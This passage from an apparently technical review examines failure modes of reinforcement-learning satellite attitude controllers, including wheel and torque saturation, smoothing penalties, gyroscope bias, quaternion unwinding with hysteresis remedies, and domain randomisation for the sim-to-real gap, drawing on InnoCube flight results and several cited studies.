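Engineers also call a wheel saturated when it has reached its top speed. Unlike torque saturation, which ends as soon as the command falls, wheel-speed saturation lasts until the wheel sheds momentum. Even small commands can cause it if they persist.

Djebko and colleagues estimated from flight data that InnoCube has a permanent magnetic moment of about 0.46 A·m², which is more than a single one of its magnetorquers can cancel. In a field of 40 microtesla, this produces a disturbance of up to 0.018 mN·m, less than 1 per cent of a wheel's torque limit. If the disturbance kept its direction, a wheel holding the satellite against it would reach its momentum limit of 30 mN·m·s in about 27 minutes, while the plotted torque commands still looked harmless. Test logs therefore need to include wheel speeds as well as torques.

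The simulator also needs the correct limit on wheel momentum. Djebko and colleagues list 30 mN·m·s for the hardware, but the top speed and wheel inertia in their simulation model imply about 98 mN·m·s. A policy trained in that model could hold full torque for 49 seconds before the wheel saturated, while the hardware figure allows only 15 seconds. The lower speed limits enforced in flight made the difference unimportant on InnoCube, but on a mission without them, the wheels could saturate sooner than they did in simulation.

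A policy can avoid the wheels' speed limit only if its inputs indicate how close the wheels are to it. InnoCube's policy receives the wheel speeds as inputs. The policy of El-Dalahmeh and colleagues receives only the attitude error and the angular velocity, although its wheels are limited to 1,500 revolutions per minute, so it responds in the same way whether a wheel is at rest or nearly at its limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* caps the commands at 2 mN·m, half of the available torque, partly to delay wheel saturation. Halving the torque makes the fastest possible turn take about 41 per cent longer.

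### How training gets stuck at the limit

In SAC, the command a is tanh(u), where u is the policy network's raw output. By the chain rule, the gradient that trains the policy therefore contains the slope of tanh:

∂Q/∂u = (∂Q/∂a)(1 − a²)

The factor 1 − a² is 0.19 when the command is at 90 per cent of the limit and 0.02 at 99 per cent, where only a fiftieth of the critics' gradient reaches the network. The Adam optimiser would compensate if every gradient shrank by the same factor, but a batch mixes many states, and those with saturated commands contribute very little to the average.

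*Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) describes how saturation also reduces random exploration. If u is 5, random noise of ±0.5 changes the torque by about 0.02 per cent of the limit, so the replay buffer contains almost no evidence of what a smaller torque would have done.

SAC's entropy bonus counteracts saturation. With the tanh correction that Haarnoja and colleagues include in the policy's probability density, the bonus pushes u back towards zero with a strength of 2αa, which does not vanish at the torque limit. Suppose the critics' estimate rises with slope 1 towards full torque. Ignoring the random spread of u, the command a then settles where 1 − a² = 2αa. This is about 90 per cent of the limit when the temperature α is 0.1, but 99.9 per cent when α is 0.001, the value in the failing SAC runs. The slope of tanh there is 0.002, so if the slope of the critics'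 estimate later reversed, the gradient reaching u would be only a five-hundredth of its strength at the command.

Those runs also used a high learning rate, which worsens saturation. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) identifies this as a main cause of saturation in aircraft controllers, because large weight updates push the inputs to tanh into its flat region. With the paper's own method, these inputs stayed within ±0.6 after training, where the slope is at least 0.7. The inputs are easy to log and show how deeply a policy is saturated, which the torque cannot show because inputs of 4 and 40 give practically the same command.

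### Four variants, four failures

In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) studied how a policy comes to command torque at the limit. They trained ADHDP, the older actor-critic method, on a rigid spacecraft with an inertia of about 1 kg·m² and a torque limit of 0.5 N·m per axis. Each of the 100 training episodes started at rest, 20 degrees off target, and lasted up to 50 seconds. The spacecraft could turn 20 degrees and stop in less than two seconds, so a sensible turn would not need near-maximum torque late in an episode.

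The basic version of the actor-critic controller ended with the torques on two axes almost saturated and the attitude diverging. The second version added a lagging target network and updated the actor less often. The third also scaled down the costs, limited the influence of large critic errors and added noise to the actions in the critic's targets. The fourth was the same as the third but without the noise. None of the four recovered. The added techniques made the critic's errors smaller and steadier, but the torques still went to their limits.

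To see why, Liu and colleagues plotted an actor loss landscape, which applies the critic match loss landscape method to the actor's weights. The height of the surface is the average cost that the frozen final critic assigns to the actor's commands. For the basic version, the surface was a nearly flat valley, where a wide range of weights gave almost the same cost. For the other versions, it was a wedge, steep in one direction and flat in the other. Liu and colleagues argue that the updates follow the steep direction until the torque reaches its limit, then stall on the flat part.

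The flatness could equally result from the saturation. Once a command is at its limit, changing the weights hardly changes the torque, so the cost hardly changes either. The study has no successful ADHDP run on this task to compare with.

The discount factor, which all four versions shared, is another possible cause. With γ at 0.95 and steps of 0.01 seconds, a cost one second away keeps 0.6 per cent of its weight. A cost 0.2 seconds away loses about two thirds of its weight, and in that time full torque turns a craft at rest by only about half a degree. The discounted cost that the critic was trained to estimate therefore depended little on how a torque would change the attitude.

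Liu and colleagues suggest penalising control effort more strongly, rescaling the actor's output, or penalising commands near the limit, but they did not test these changes. A stronger penalty is plausible here, because the per-step penalty for holding one axis at full torque was only about 4 per cent of that for the initial pointing error. But a penalty only works if the critic learns to account for it, and the drifting SAC run saturated even though its torque penalty was eight times as large as its initial pointing penalty.

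### When full torque is correct

The fastest way to turn a spacecraft from rest to rest about one axis is bang-bang control, which applies full torque one way and then full torque the other. The switch comes when the angle left equals the angle needed to stop, ω²/(2A), where ω is the turn rate and A is the angular acceleration at full torque. For a 90-degree turn about one of InnoCube's broad axes, this means 5.8 seconds of acceleration and 5.8 seconds of braking, with a peak rate of about 15.5 degrees per second. If the switch came one second late, the satellite would stop 34 degrees past the target.

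A minimum-time controller saturates almost constantly but still uses feedback, because the state determines when the torque reverses. Engineers can tell it from a failed policy by checking whether the command changes sign when braking should begin. As the spacecraft settles at the target, the command should approach zero, or the small torque that cancels a steady disturbance. A second run from the mirror-image starting state should reverse the commands. A policy stuck at its limit fails this check because it commands torque in the same direction on either side of the target.

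The share of saturated commands is a poor substitute for measuring task performance. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) tested soft actor-critic (SAC) on a frictionless cart that had to reach a target and stop in minimum time. The optimal solution is full thrust one way, then a single switch to full thrust the other way. Over ten seeds, ordinary SAC reached the target every time and took 31.6 steps on average, against 30.3 for a hand-calibrated optimum, although only 32 per cent of its commands were at 90 per cent of the limit or more.

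Shamass then added a term to the policy's training that restored the signal lost to tanh. The policy saturated in 99 per cent of steps and reached the target in 2 per cent of runs, because the term kept rewarding movement towards the limit when the cart needed to brake. When the term was active only close to the limit, the cart still reached the target in only 58 per cent of runs, even though just 5 per cent of commands saturated.

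This result suggests that tanh alone doesn't explain why policies saturate. With ordinary settings, SAC learned both to reach the limit and to leave it. But those policies never started deep in saturation, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy could recover if a bad critic drove it there.

Saturation also varies widely between training methods on the same task. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a simulated humanoid in a maze. Commands exceeded 95 per cent of the limit 0.7 per cent of the time with one method and 92.3 per cent of the time with the other.

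### Why learned policies favour the extremes

The reward often makes extreme commands optimal. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues explain why in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every optimal control must satisfy. If the reward contains no penalty for torque, and torque enters the equations of motion linearly, the quantity to maximise at each instant varies linearly with torque. It is therefore largest at one of the torque limits, so the best command is full torque in one direction or the other. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the torque, the best command is full torque or none. A penalty proportional to the square of the torque generally makes intermediate commands best.

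Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual bell curve over actions with a choice between the two extremes in four algorithms, including SAC and PPO. On most of their simulated robots, the restricted policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies had mostly converged to extreme actions anyway. On one task, swinging up a pole on a cart and balancing it, the ordinary policy showed the healthy pattern described above, using full force for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

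The Delft rewards penalise squared torque, so the theory does not justify holding full torque in those runs. It is more relevant when a designer leaves torque out of the reward and does not expect the resulting behaviour.

Seyde and colleagues also found extreme policies about as robust as ordinary ones to noise, delay and slower control, possibly because the robots' own mechanics smooth out the jumps. On a satellite, the amount of smoothing depends on the length of a control step. If InnoCube's torque command about its long axis alternated between its two limits every second, the satellite would swing back and forth through about 3 degrees. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the same torques would move it by about a thousandth of a degree, but the wheel motor would have to reverse its torque fifty times a second.

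### Where rapid switching comes from

A policy can learn to switch even when the task doesn't require it. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a one-dimensional tracking problem without noise or complicated dynamics, in which the ideal command equals the error. Policies trained with TD3 and other algorithms learned something close to a switch, with a large command in one direction for positive errors and in the other for negative errors, and then oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the algorithms fall into this behaviour early in training and fail to escape it. They also found that networks are more prone to it when they issue commands much faster than the controlled system can respond.

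Sensor noise adds to the problem. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the rate at which a command changes into two parts:

|da/dt| ≤ |J ds/dt| + |J| |dε/dt|

Here s is the true state, ε is the measurement noise, and J is the policy's slope, the matrix of changes in command per unit change in each input. A steep policy therefore amplifies noise. InnoCube's PD law has a gentle slope, so gyroscope noise of 0.014 degrees per second, the simulator's figure for one broad axis, changes the command by about 0.004 mN·m, less than the smallest torque the wheel can deliver. With a switch-like policy, the same noise could move the command from one limit to the other, a jump of 4 mN·m.

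Rapid switching between torque limits heats and wears the hardware and makes it vibrate. Heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and therefore of the torque, so switching between the full limits produces a hundred times as much heat as switching between torques a tenth as large. If the switching matches the natural frequency of a solar panel or antenna, the vibration can build up. With damping at 1 per cent of critical, a sinusoidal torque at that frequency bends the part about 50 times as far as a steady torque of the same size. Classical controllers can cause the same problems; El-Dalahmeh and colleagues list chattering and actuator wear among the drawbacks of sliding mode control, which also relies on switching.

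### Smoothing the commands

Filtering the policy's output to smooth the torque commands changes the closed loop, because the filter adds a delay that was absent in training. On the simple tracking problem, Mysore and colleagues tried filters tuned for a conventional controller. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place requires giving the policy a history of past states, which makes the task harder to learn. Mysore and colleagues could not get this to work on their drone.

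Djebko and colleagues instead add a penalty on command changes to the reward. For InnoCube, the penalty is 50 times the squared change since the previous step, with commands scaled from −1 to 1. Fully reversing one wheel's command in a single step incurs a penalty of 200, while the best possible reward for a step is 21. Spreading the reversal evenly over ten steps reduces the total penalty to 20 but takes ten seconds. The policy receives its previous command as an input because the penalty for a new command depends on it.

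The penalty was meant to stop the policy from switching between extreme commands to exploit a new penalty on rotation rate. Djebko and colleagues did not measure the effect of the switching penalty separately. In experiments by Seyde and colleagues, penalties on the size of commands and on changes between them made a simulated four-legged robot's actions smaller and smoother, but its performance under the original reward fell and its gait became only slightly more robust. When rewards were rare, a penalty on the size of commands led ordinary policies to do almost nothing and never find the reward.

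Smoothness regularisation leaves the reward alone and adds penalties to the policy's own training loss. The method of Mysore and colleagues, CAPS, has two. A temporal term penalises the difference between the commands for consecutive states, and a spatial term penalises the difference between the commands for a state and a slightly perturbed copy of it. They trained drone controllers with PPO to follow commanded rotation rates and flew them:

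| Controller | Mean tracking error, degrees per second | Mean current, amperes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| PPO, both terms | 9.3 | 4.9 |

With both terms, the controller drew 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight but had nearly twice the tracking error. Some of the difference may come from the reward, which was also simpler. The comparison is sobering for satellite use because the conventional controller had the lowest error of all while drawing about a third of Neuroflight's current.

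SAC seems to need less smoothing than some similar algorithms. Mysore and colleagues scored smoothness by weighting each frequency in the command signal by its amplitude. On a simulated pendulum, before any regularisation, SAC's commands were about five times as smooth as TD3's by this measure. CAPS improved SAC's score by 47 per cent, but the pendulum took longer to reach its target.

More recent work suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. Ahn and colleagues keep only the temporal term and raise its weight steadily from zero during training, so the policy first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. They prove that the temporal term also limits how much commands can differ between states that lead to the same next state, which helps explain why it reduces sensitivity to noise without a spatial term. Across five simulated tasks, each with SAC and PPO, the method improved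 the smoothness score by 63 per cent on average without reducing the reward. For SAC on the pendulum, the improvement was 70 per cent.

On a simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC, applying the final weight from the start cut the average reward from 3,656 to 2,572, while increasing the weight gradually raised it to 4,251. Training took about 20 per cent longer than without regularisation. The comparison with rival methods is less reliable, because Ahn and colleagues tuned their own method for these tasks but ran most of the others with settings from earlier work. None of the tasks involved a spacecraft, so a team would have to measure the effect on settling time and pointing error for itself.

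During training, standard SAC draws fresh noise at every step, so the simulated wheels receive jittery commands. State-dependent exploration instead computes the noise from the state, using random coefficients that stay fixed for many steps, so similar states get similar noise and the commands vary smoothly. Djebko and colleagues used it with their version of PPO to avoid oscillating commands, and drew new coefficients only once per block of collected data. They report no run without it, so its contribution to the smoothness of InnoCube's controller is unknown.

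## Drift, constant pointing error and turning the long way round

Torques near the limit showed that something was wrong in the drifting Delft run, but engineers can't see from a torque plot that a policy has settled a degree off target, is holding the wrong attitude because of sensor errors, or is turning the craft through 350 degrees to correct a 10-degree error.

### A steady disturbance leaves a steady error

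Take a craft that turns about one axis under a PD law, while a constant disturbance torque d pushes on it:

Jθ̈ = −kθ − cθ̇ + d

Once the craft has come to rest, both derivatives are zero and the remaining error is

θ = d/k

The damping c does not affect the constant pointing error, so only a higher gain k reduces it. For small angles, k is half of InnoCube's attitude gain, or about 2.0 × 10⁻³ N·m per radian. The satellite's own magnetism can produce a disturbance of 0.018 mN·m, which would leave it about 0.5 degrees off target around a broad axis. The gain around the long axis is a fifth as large, so the same disturbance would cause an error of 2.6 degrees. Doubling the gains would halve both errors, but the attitude term would then reach the wheels' torque limit at 29 degrees off target instead of 60.

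The same argument applies to any policy that computes its torque from the current attitude and rotation rate alone. To hold the craft still, the policy has to output exactly −d, which it does only at certain attitudes. The target can be one of these attitudes for only one value of d.

A wheel that cannot deliver very small torques has a similar effect. When the long-axis error is below about 2 degrees, InnoCube's PD law commands less than the simulator's minimum wheel torque of 0.015 mN·m, so a wheel with that limit would not respond. Djebko and colleagues recorded one flight of this law in December 2025 in which the long-axis error stayed between 1.8 and 2.0 degrees for 80 seconds. They attribute the PD law's larger errors to its modest design requirements, but the minimum torque would account for this error almost exactly.

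To find a constant pointing error, an engineer can simulate a fixed torque about each axis, in both directions, and wait several settling times. The engineer then records the mean error over the final stretch, because a small standard deviation shows only that the craft is holding still, possibly at the wrong attitude. If doubling the torque doubles the mean error, the controller has no way to remove the error.

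### Ways of cancelling the disturbance

The classical remedy is an integral term, which adds up the error over time and commands a torque against the total:

τ = −kθ − cθ̇ − kᵢ∫θ dt

The craft can now come to rest only when θ is zero, because otherwise the integral keeps changing. The integral term then supplies the torque that cancels d. In the one-axis model the loop is stable as long as ck is greater than Jkᵢ, so too strong an integral term makes the craft oscillate. The integral also builds up during long turns at full torque and then causes overshoot, so engineers usually freeze it while the command is saturated. *Globally stabilizing proportional-integral-derivative control laws for rigid-body attitude tracking* extends integral control to rotation about all three axes, with convergence to a moving target under constant disturbance torques.

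A learned policy can receive the integral as an extra input, but training has to include a variety of steady disturbances, or it will not reward the network for using that input. The policy can also receive its own previous command and add a correction to it at each step, so that the command stops changing only when the correction is zero. This amounts to an integral term, but supplying the previous command does not ensure that the network learns to use it this way.

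InnoCube's policy receives its previous command and also two consecutive states, a technique called stacking observations. In principle these are enough to calculate the disturbance. Ignoring the coupling between axes,

d = J(ωₜ − ωₜ₋₁)/Δt − τₜ₋₁

The subtraction removes any constant gyroscope bias but not the noise. With the simulator's noise figures, one such estimate about a broad axis has an error of about 0.015 mN·m, nearly as large as the 0.018 mN·m disturbance. About the long axis, where the inertia is smaller, the error is only 0.003 mN·m. Two stacked states therefore give a poor estimate of the disturbance about two of the three axes, and a longer history would help.

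Recurrent networks keep a longer history in an internal state. In *Deep reinforcement learning for spacecraft attitude tracking manoeuvres*, Loettgen, Ceriotti and colleagues (2023) used PPO, not SAC, to train policies with and without one such network, the long short-term memory (LSTM), on a simulated 6 kg satellite that had to follow a moving target. When they withheld the target's rotation rate, the best policy without memory had a mean error of 1.23 degrees, and the best LSTM policy had 0.15 degrees. A policy that received the rate directly had 0.07 degrees. On targets whose rate varied, adding an LSTM to a policy that already received the rate raised the error from 0.13 to 0.16 degrees. These results show that memory can recover a hidden quantity, but the researchers did not test disturbance torques.

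The most direct remedy is to average the disturbance estimate over many steps and subtract it from the policy's command. Averaging is a standard method that engineers can check, and the policy then has to correct only the small disturbance that remains. The estimator adds dynamics that were absent in training, so the policy needs retraining, or at least retesting, with the estimator in place.

### Holding the wrong attitude

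In the InnoCube experiments, the on-board software had no absolute attitude reference, so it calculated attitude by integrating the gyroscope's rate readings. If the readings contain a constant bias b, the calculated attitude changes at the rate ω + b, where ω is the craft's true rate. A perfect controller then holds the calculated attitude constant by turning the craft at −b, and the telemetry shows zero error while the craft rotates steadily away from its target.

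From flight data, Djebko and colleagues estimated a gyroscope bias of 0.76 degrees per second on one axis. Without their correction, the satellite would have made almost two unnoticed turns in a 15-minute experiment. Their simulator allows for a typical remaining bias of 0.1 degrees per second about the long axis, which adds up to 12 degrees over a two-minute manoeuvre. They state that their accuracy figures describe control relative to the integrated gyroscope readings, so the figures don't show where the satellite really pointed.

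A gyroscope bias does much less harm if another sensor measures attitude, because the bias then enters the PD law only through the damping term. It shifts the resting point by cb/k. With InnoCube's gains, a bias of 0.1 degrees per second would cause a constant pointing error of about 0.75 degrees.

A policy trained with SAC nevertheless failed under gyroscope errors of this size. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations*, Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025) simulated a 25 kg satellite modelled on CAPSTONE, a NASA mission to the Moon. The policy had to keep an antenna pointed within 10 degrees of a target, which is half the width of the antenna's beam. They defined 14 cases with different faults, trained a separate policy for each, and tested every policy from six random starting states. The main measure was the share of time the antenna spent within 10 degrees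 of the target.

The share was 98.2 per cent with no faults and 98.6 per cent with random gyroscope noise of 0.1 degrees per second. But the policy failed when each episode had its own constant bias, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second. It also failed under gyroscope bias drift, in which the bias wanders randomly over time, when the drift parameter was 0.01 or 0.001 degrees per second, but not when the team reduced it to 0.0001.

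Noise averages out and drift accumulates, so the noise and drift figures are not directly comparable. After t seconds, a random walk with parameter σ has typically moved by σ√t. Over a 2,500-second test, a parameter of 0.001 produces a bias of about 0.05 degrees per second, and the parameter that the policy could handle produces about 0.005. The attitude reading was correct in these cases, so a PD law with InnoCube's ratio of gains would be off by only about 0.4 degrees at the larger bias. The policy therefore had the information it needed to stay within 10 degrees but had not learned to use it.

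Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training contained too few examples. Noise takes a new value at every step, while a constant bias keeps one value for the whole episode. If the training episodes lasted 2,500 seconds with ten torque updates per second, two million steps would hold only about 80 full episodes. More training might therefore keep the craft within the limit, but this policy still could not cancel the bias, because its network has no memory and cannot separate rotation from bias in a single rate reading.

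In the same study, the antenna stayed within the limit 98.4 per cent of the time with torque noise and a fixed offset of about 30 degrees in the attitude reading. Zhang and colleagues describe the offset as unknown to the policy, but it was the same in every training episode, so the network could learn to aim about 30 degrees to one side. A different offset in flight would make that correction wrong.

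The imitation-learning half of the study does not address the gyroscope failures. A second SAC policy learned from recordings of the first and earned reward when another network could not distinguish its behaviour from the original's. It learned faster than the first policy but was less accurate under drift, staying within the limit 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent for the first. The team did not train an imitator for constant bias because there was no successful controller to copy.

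A bias estimator is the better-supported remedy. *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking* proves that the craft still converges to its target when the bias in its rate measurements is estimated continuously with the help of attitude measurements. The method needs a separate attitude measurement because no estimator can distinguish a constant bias from a slow rotation using a gyroscope alone.

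Tests for sensor error must score the policy on the simulator's true attitude, not on the sensor reading the policy receives. They should also use a new bias in every run, including values absent from training, and last long enough for drift to accumulate. In orbit, only an independent instrument such as a star tracker can reveal the difference between the true attitude and the reading.

### Rewards that are nearly flat at the target

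Some policies stop short of the target even with perfect sensors and no disturbance, because the reward barely distinguishes a small error from none. The pointing term in the Delft reward is 1 − η², which many papers write as 1 − q₀². It equals sin²(θ/2), so it falls with the square of the angle:

- At 10 degrees it is 0.0076.
- At 1 degree it is 0.000076, a hundred times smaller.

The Delft weight of 10 penalises a 1-degree error by 0.00076 per step. Holding a torque of 0.09 N·m, less than 2 per cent of the limit, incurs the same penalty. With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalties for an error that lasted forever would add up to only 0.076, about a quarter of the penalty for a single step at the starting attitude.

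Classical optimal control routinely uses a quadratic penalty and obtains laws that remove small errors completely. However, classical optimal control computes the optimum exactly, whereas SAC has to find it through a critic. If the critic's estimates are off by more than 0.076, the policy gets no reliable signal about the last degree of pointing error.

Two policies flew on the InnoCube satellite. In the reward for the earlier one, the main term stopped depending on the pointing error once the satellite was within 1 degree of its target, and then rewarded only slow rotation. On its first flight, this policy held a mean error of 0.44 degrees about one axis for more than four and a half minutes. For the second policy, Djebko and colleagues added a term worth 0.26 points at 1 degree, rising to 10 on target. Over 13 manoeuvres, its mean error never exceeded 0.21 degrees about any axis. This comparison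 only suggests that the added term reduced the error, since it rests on one flight of the earlier policy and the team also changed other parts of the training.

Loettgen and colleagues chose a reward that never flattens out, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the previous error to the current one. It gives one point for each halving of the error, whether from 10 degrees to 5 or from 0.1 to 0.05. Even so, on targets moving at a constant rate their best policy had a mean error about eight times that of a tuned PD-type law.

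A suitable test starts the craft 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees off target, at rest and free of disturbances. If the error does not shrink, the fault lies in the policy. The same fault is visible without simulation in a plot of torque against error, where the curve is either flat around zero error or crosses zero torque away from the target.

### Turning the long way round

*A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* (Bhat and Bernstein, 2000) gives a simple example of a controller that turns a craft needlessly. A body rotates about one axis under the law τ = −kθ − cω. It starts at rest with θ at 720 degrees, which is already the target orientation. The law still drives θ to zero, which turns the body through two full rotations.

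The PD law built on ε alone has the same fault, known as unwinding, when the software represents an attitude close to the target with η near −1. This can happen after a large rotation if the software tracks the quaternion continuously. Bhat and Bernstein point out that unwinding wastes fuel and causes vibration.

Learned policies can also turn the long way round. When Loettgen and colleagues gave their networks quaternions, the policies learned to aim for η = 1 or η = −1 but not both, and took the long way half the time. Rotation matrices, tables of nine numbers that are the same for q and −q, gave better tracking. However, *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations* (2025), which also used PPO, found that the two representations performed similarly.

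SAC has a related difficulty when a policy's output is an orientation. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested SAC, PPO and TD3 on such tasks. With quaternion outputs, the critic learns that two opposite quaternions are equally good and pulls the policy towards both. A policy that outputs torques avoids this conflict, though it still has two equally good directions to turn when the craft is 180 degrees off target.

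Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *On Quaternion-Based Attitude Control and the Unwinding Phenomenon*, call a law consistent if it gives the same torque for q and −q at the same rotation rate. An engineer can test a network for unwinding with little computation, and without simulating any motion, by feeding it both quaternions for each of thousands of attitudes and comparing the outputs. In full simulations that start with the craft at rest, the total angle turned should be close to the initial error.

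### Why no continuous law works from every start

Consistency removes unwinding, but from some starting states the craft still never reaches its target. If the craft rotates about one axis, its possible attitudes form a circle. A craft that starts slightly to either side of the target returns from that side. Somewhere around the circle, the starting states that return from the left meet those that return from the right. A craft that starts at this boundary never reaches the target, because a continuous law cannot send it either way.

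Bhat and Bernstein prove the general result by contradiction. They assume that a continuous law makes the target globally asymptotically stable, then consider the motions of craft released at rest from every possible attitude. Because the law is continuous, craft that start close together stay close together for any fixed time, and stability keeps them together near the target. The motions would therefore shrink the whole set of attitudes smoothly to a single point within itself. This is topologically impossible because the set is finite in extent and has no edge, like a circle or the surface of a sphere. The theorem also covers continuous controllers with internal memory, so using a recurrent network does not avoid the problem.

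The exceptional starting states can be so rare that a craft almost never begins in one exactly, but in practice slowness near them is a problem. Under the consistent law τ = −cηε − Kω, the attitude torque is proportional to sin θ. At 179 degrees from the target, that torque is less than 2 per cent of its maximum, so a craft at rest there takes a long time to start turning.

### The sign flip and hysteresis

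The usual remedy is to replace q by −q whenever η is negative. InnoCube's software does this before the quaternion enters the network, so the policy receives only the representation that corresponds to the shorter turn. The combined law is then discontinuous, and the command jumps from one direction of turn to the other as the craft passes 180 degrees from its target.

Sensor noise can trigger that jump repeatedly. Mayhew and colleagues prove, for a simplified model in which the controller sets the rotation rate directly, that even arbitrarily small noise can hold the craft near 180 degrees forever. The proof relies on noise that misleads the controller at every critical moment. Ordinary random noise is less harmful. In their simulation of a craft starting at 180 degrees, with noise equivalent to tens of degrees, the sign flip delayed the turn by about 5 seconds and wasted control effort.

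InnoCube's learned controller had no visible trouble with starts at 179 and 180 degrees, settling in 102 and 66 seconds. Its other manoeuvres in the same experiment took between 52 and 124 seconds. The test was easy, however, because the attitude was calculated by adding up gyroscope readings and so changed smoothly. A noisier attitude sensor could give a different result.

Mayhew and colleagues solve the problem with hysteresis, which means that the controller changes direction only after the craft has gone clearly past the boundary. A variable h, equal to 1 or −1, records which of the two quaternions is the current goal:

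τ = −chε − Kω, with h changing sign only when hη ≤ −δ

The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. The proof that this works uses the energy-like function from the PD law with η replaced by hη, V = 2c(1 − hη) + ½ω·Jω. As before, V never rises between switches. Each switch changes V by 4chη, a drop of at least 4cδ. Since V cannot be negative, only a finite number of switches can occur, and the craft then settles at the target from any start. Bhat and Bernstein's theorem does not apply because h jumps.

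A wider threshold tolerates more noise but permits longer detours. Zhang, Jin and Su (2022) trace this trade-off through later designs in *A perspective on Attitude Control Issues and Techniques*. With δ at 0.45, as in the simulation, the craft may turn through 233 degrees when 127 would do. Most spacecraft need a far smaller threshold. Near 180 degrees, a sensor error of 0.1 degrees changes η by about 0.001, so a δ of 0.01 leaves a tenfold margin and limits the turn to about 181 degrees. *Quaternion-Based Attitude Stabilization Using Synergistic Hybrid Feedback With Minimal Potential Functions* (2024) is part of work that extends the method to families of energy-like functions, where the controller switches whenever another function in the family has a sufficiently lower value.

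Hysteresis can also be applied to the input of a learned policy, which then receives hq instead of q. The policy must be trained with the switch in place, because its inputs now include values of η slightly below zero. The convergence proof doesn't apply to the network, so the combination has to be tested in simulation. The test starts the craft at and around 180 degrees about many axes, with realistic attitude noise, and records the settling time and how many times the commanded direction reverses before the craft is under way.

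## Differences between the simulator and the satellite

Passing every test for drift and unwinding shows only that a policy can control the simulated satellite. The real satellite may be lighter than its model, its wheels may respond late or not at all, and its sensors may have errors that the simulator lacked. Any of these differences can make a closed loop that was stable in simulation unstable in orbit. Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap.

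### Errors that break a stable loop

Wrong inertia is most dangerous when the real craft is easier to turn than the simulated one. A digital controller holds each torque for a fixed time T, during which the rotation rate changes by τT/J. For a PD law with damping c about one axis, with small errors and no saturation, the loop is stable only if

cT/J < 2

On InnoCube, T is one second and the left side is about 0.35 for a broad axis. Higher inertia reduces this value and so doesn't threaten stability. If the inertia fell below about a sixth of its design value, each damping torque would reverse the rotation and leave the satellite spinning faster than before. The same limit applies to a learned policy near its target, where the slope of its torque with respect to rotation rate replaces c.

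Delay does harm because a late torque responds to a state the craft is no longer in. In the same one-axis model, InnoCube's PD law tolerates a total delay of about 3.3 seconds. Holding each torque for a second acts like a delay of half a second, so the sensors, the computer and the wheels can together add nearly three seconds more.

When a wheel stops responding, the controller can no longer use it to correct rotation about its axis, and a craft with only three wheels has no spare. The policy then receives inputs that may never have occurred in training, such as a large torque command followed by no change in rotation.

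A policy can also fail on a perfectly modelled craft if the craft starts in a state that wasn't covered in training. Retagne trained a SAC policy on a 330 kg satellite that always started at rest, turned 180 degrees about the same axis. The satellite finished 4.6 degrees off target on average from that start, but 123 degrees off from random attitudes and rotation rates. An attitude picked at random would be about as far off, at 126 degrees on average.

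A second policy, trained from varied starting attitudes, cut this error to 9.3 degrees. But Retagne drew each of the three attitude coordinates from between 0 and 1, leaving out negative values, so the starting attitudes covered only about a quarter of the possible rotation axes. The test used starting attitudes drawn the same way.

### Domain randomisation

The usual precaution is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new values for uncertain quantities at the start of each training episode. Training then maximises

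average over p of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | p ]

where p stands for the drawn values, such as inertia, gyroscope bias and starting attitude, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The policy never receives p itself, so it has to work across the whole range or infer the values from the craft's behaviour.

Because the objective is an average, it gives little weight to rare failures. In *Learning attitude control*, Djebko, Puppe and colleagues trained PPO policies for an early model of InnoCube while varying its inertia. In 10,000 test runs, the first policy occasionally oscillated around its target. A second round of training, with a reward given at the target only if the satellite was almost still, removed these outliers. The standard deviation of the reward fell from 541 to 395, but the average also fell, from 8,428 to 8,314, so an engineer who compared only the averages would have kept the first policy.

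Training on a wide range also reduces performance somewhat at any one point in it. On Retagne's 330 kg satellite, a policy trained only at that mass received a total reward of 3.73 per run, while one trained on masses from 10 to 1,000 kg received 1.62. Their final errors were closer, at 4.6 degrees for the single-mass policy and 5.3 degrees for the wide-range one. When the mass varied, the single-mass policy's average error rose to 10.7 degrees, with a standard deviation of 23.3 degrees, while the wide-range policy's average error was 4.9 degrees.

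The drawn values should also describe satellites that could exist. For the early InnoCube model, the team drew each of the three moments of inertia independently, between 0.6 times the smallest and 1.4 times the largest design value. No principal moment of a rigid body can exceed the sum of the other two, and about 40 per cent of such draws break this rule. The simulator can still solve the equations, but much of the policy's training is then on impossible satellites. Drawing masses and their positions, and calculating the inertia from them, avoids the problem.

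Widening the range of simulator parameters doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, varying the inertia doesn't expose a policy to a wheel that fails to respond to commands for 20 seconds. The policy may still handle such a failure, since robustness to one error sometimes helps with another, but its performance in simulation gives no evidence of whether it will.

### SAC on satellites from 10 to 1,000 kilograms

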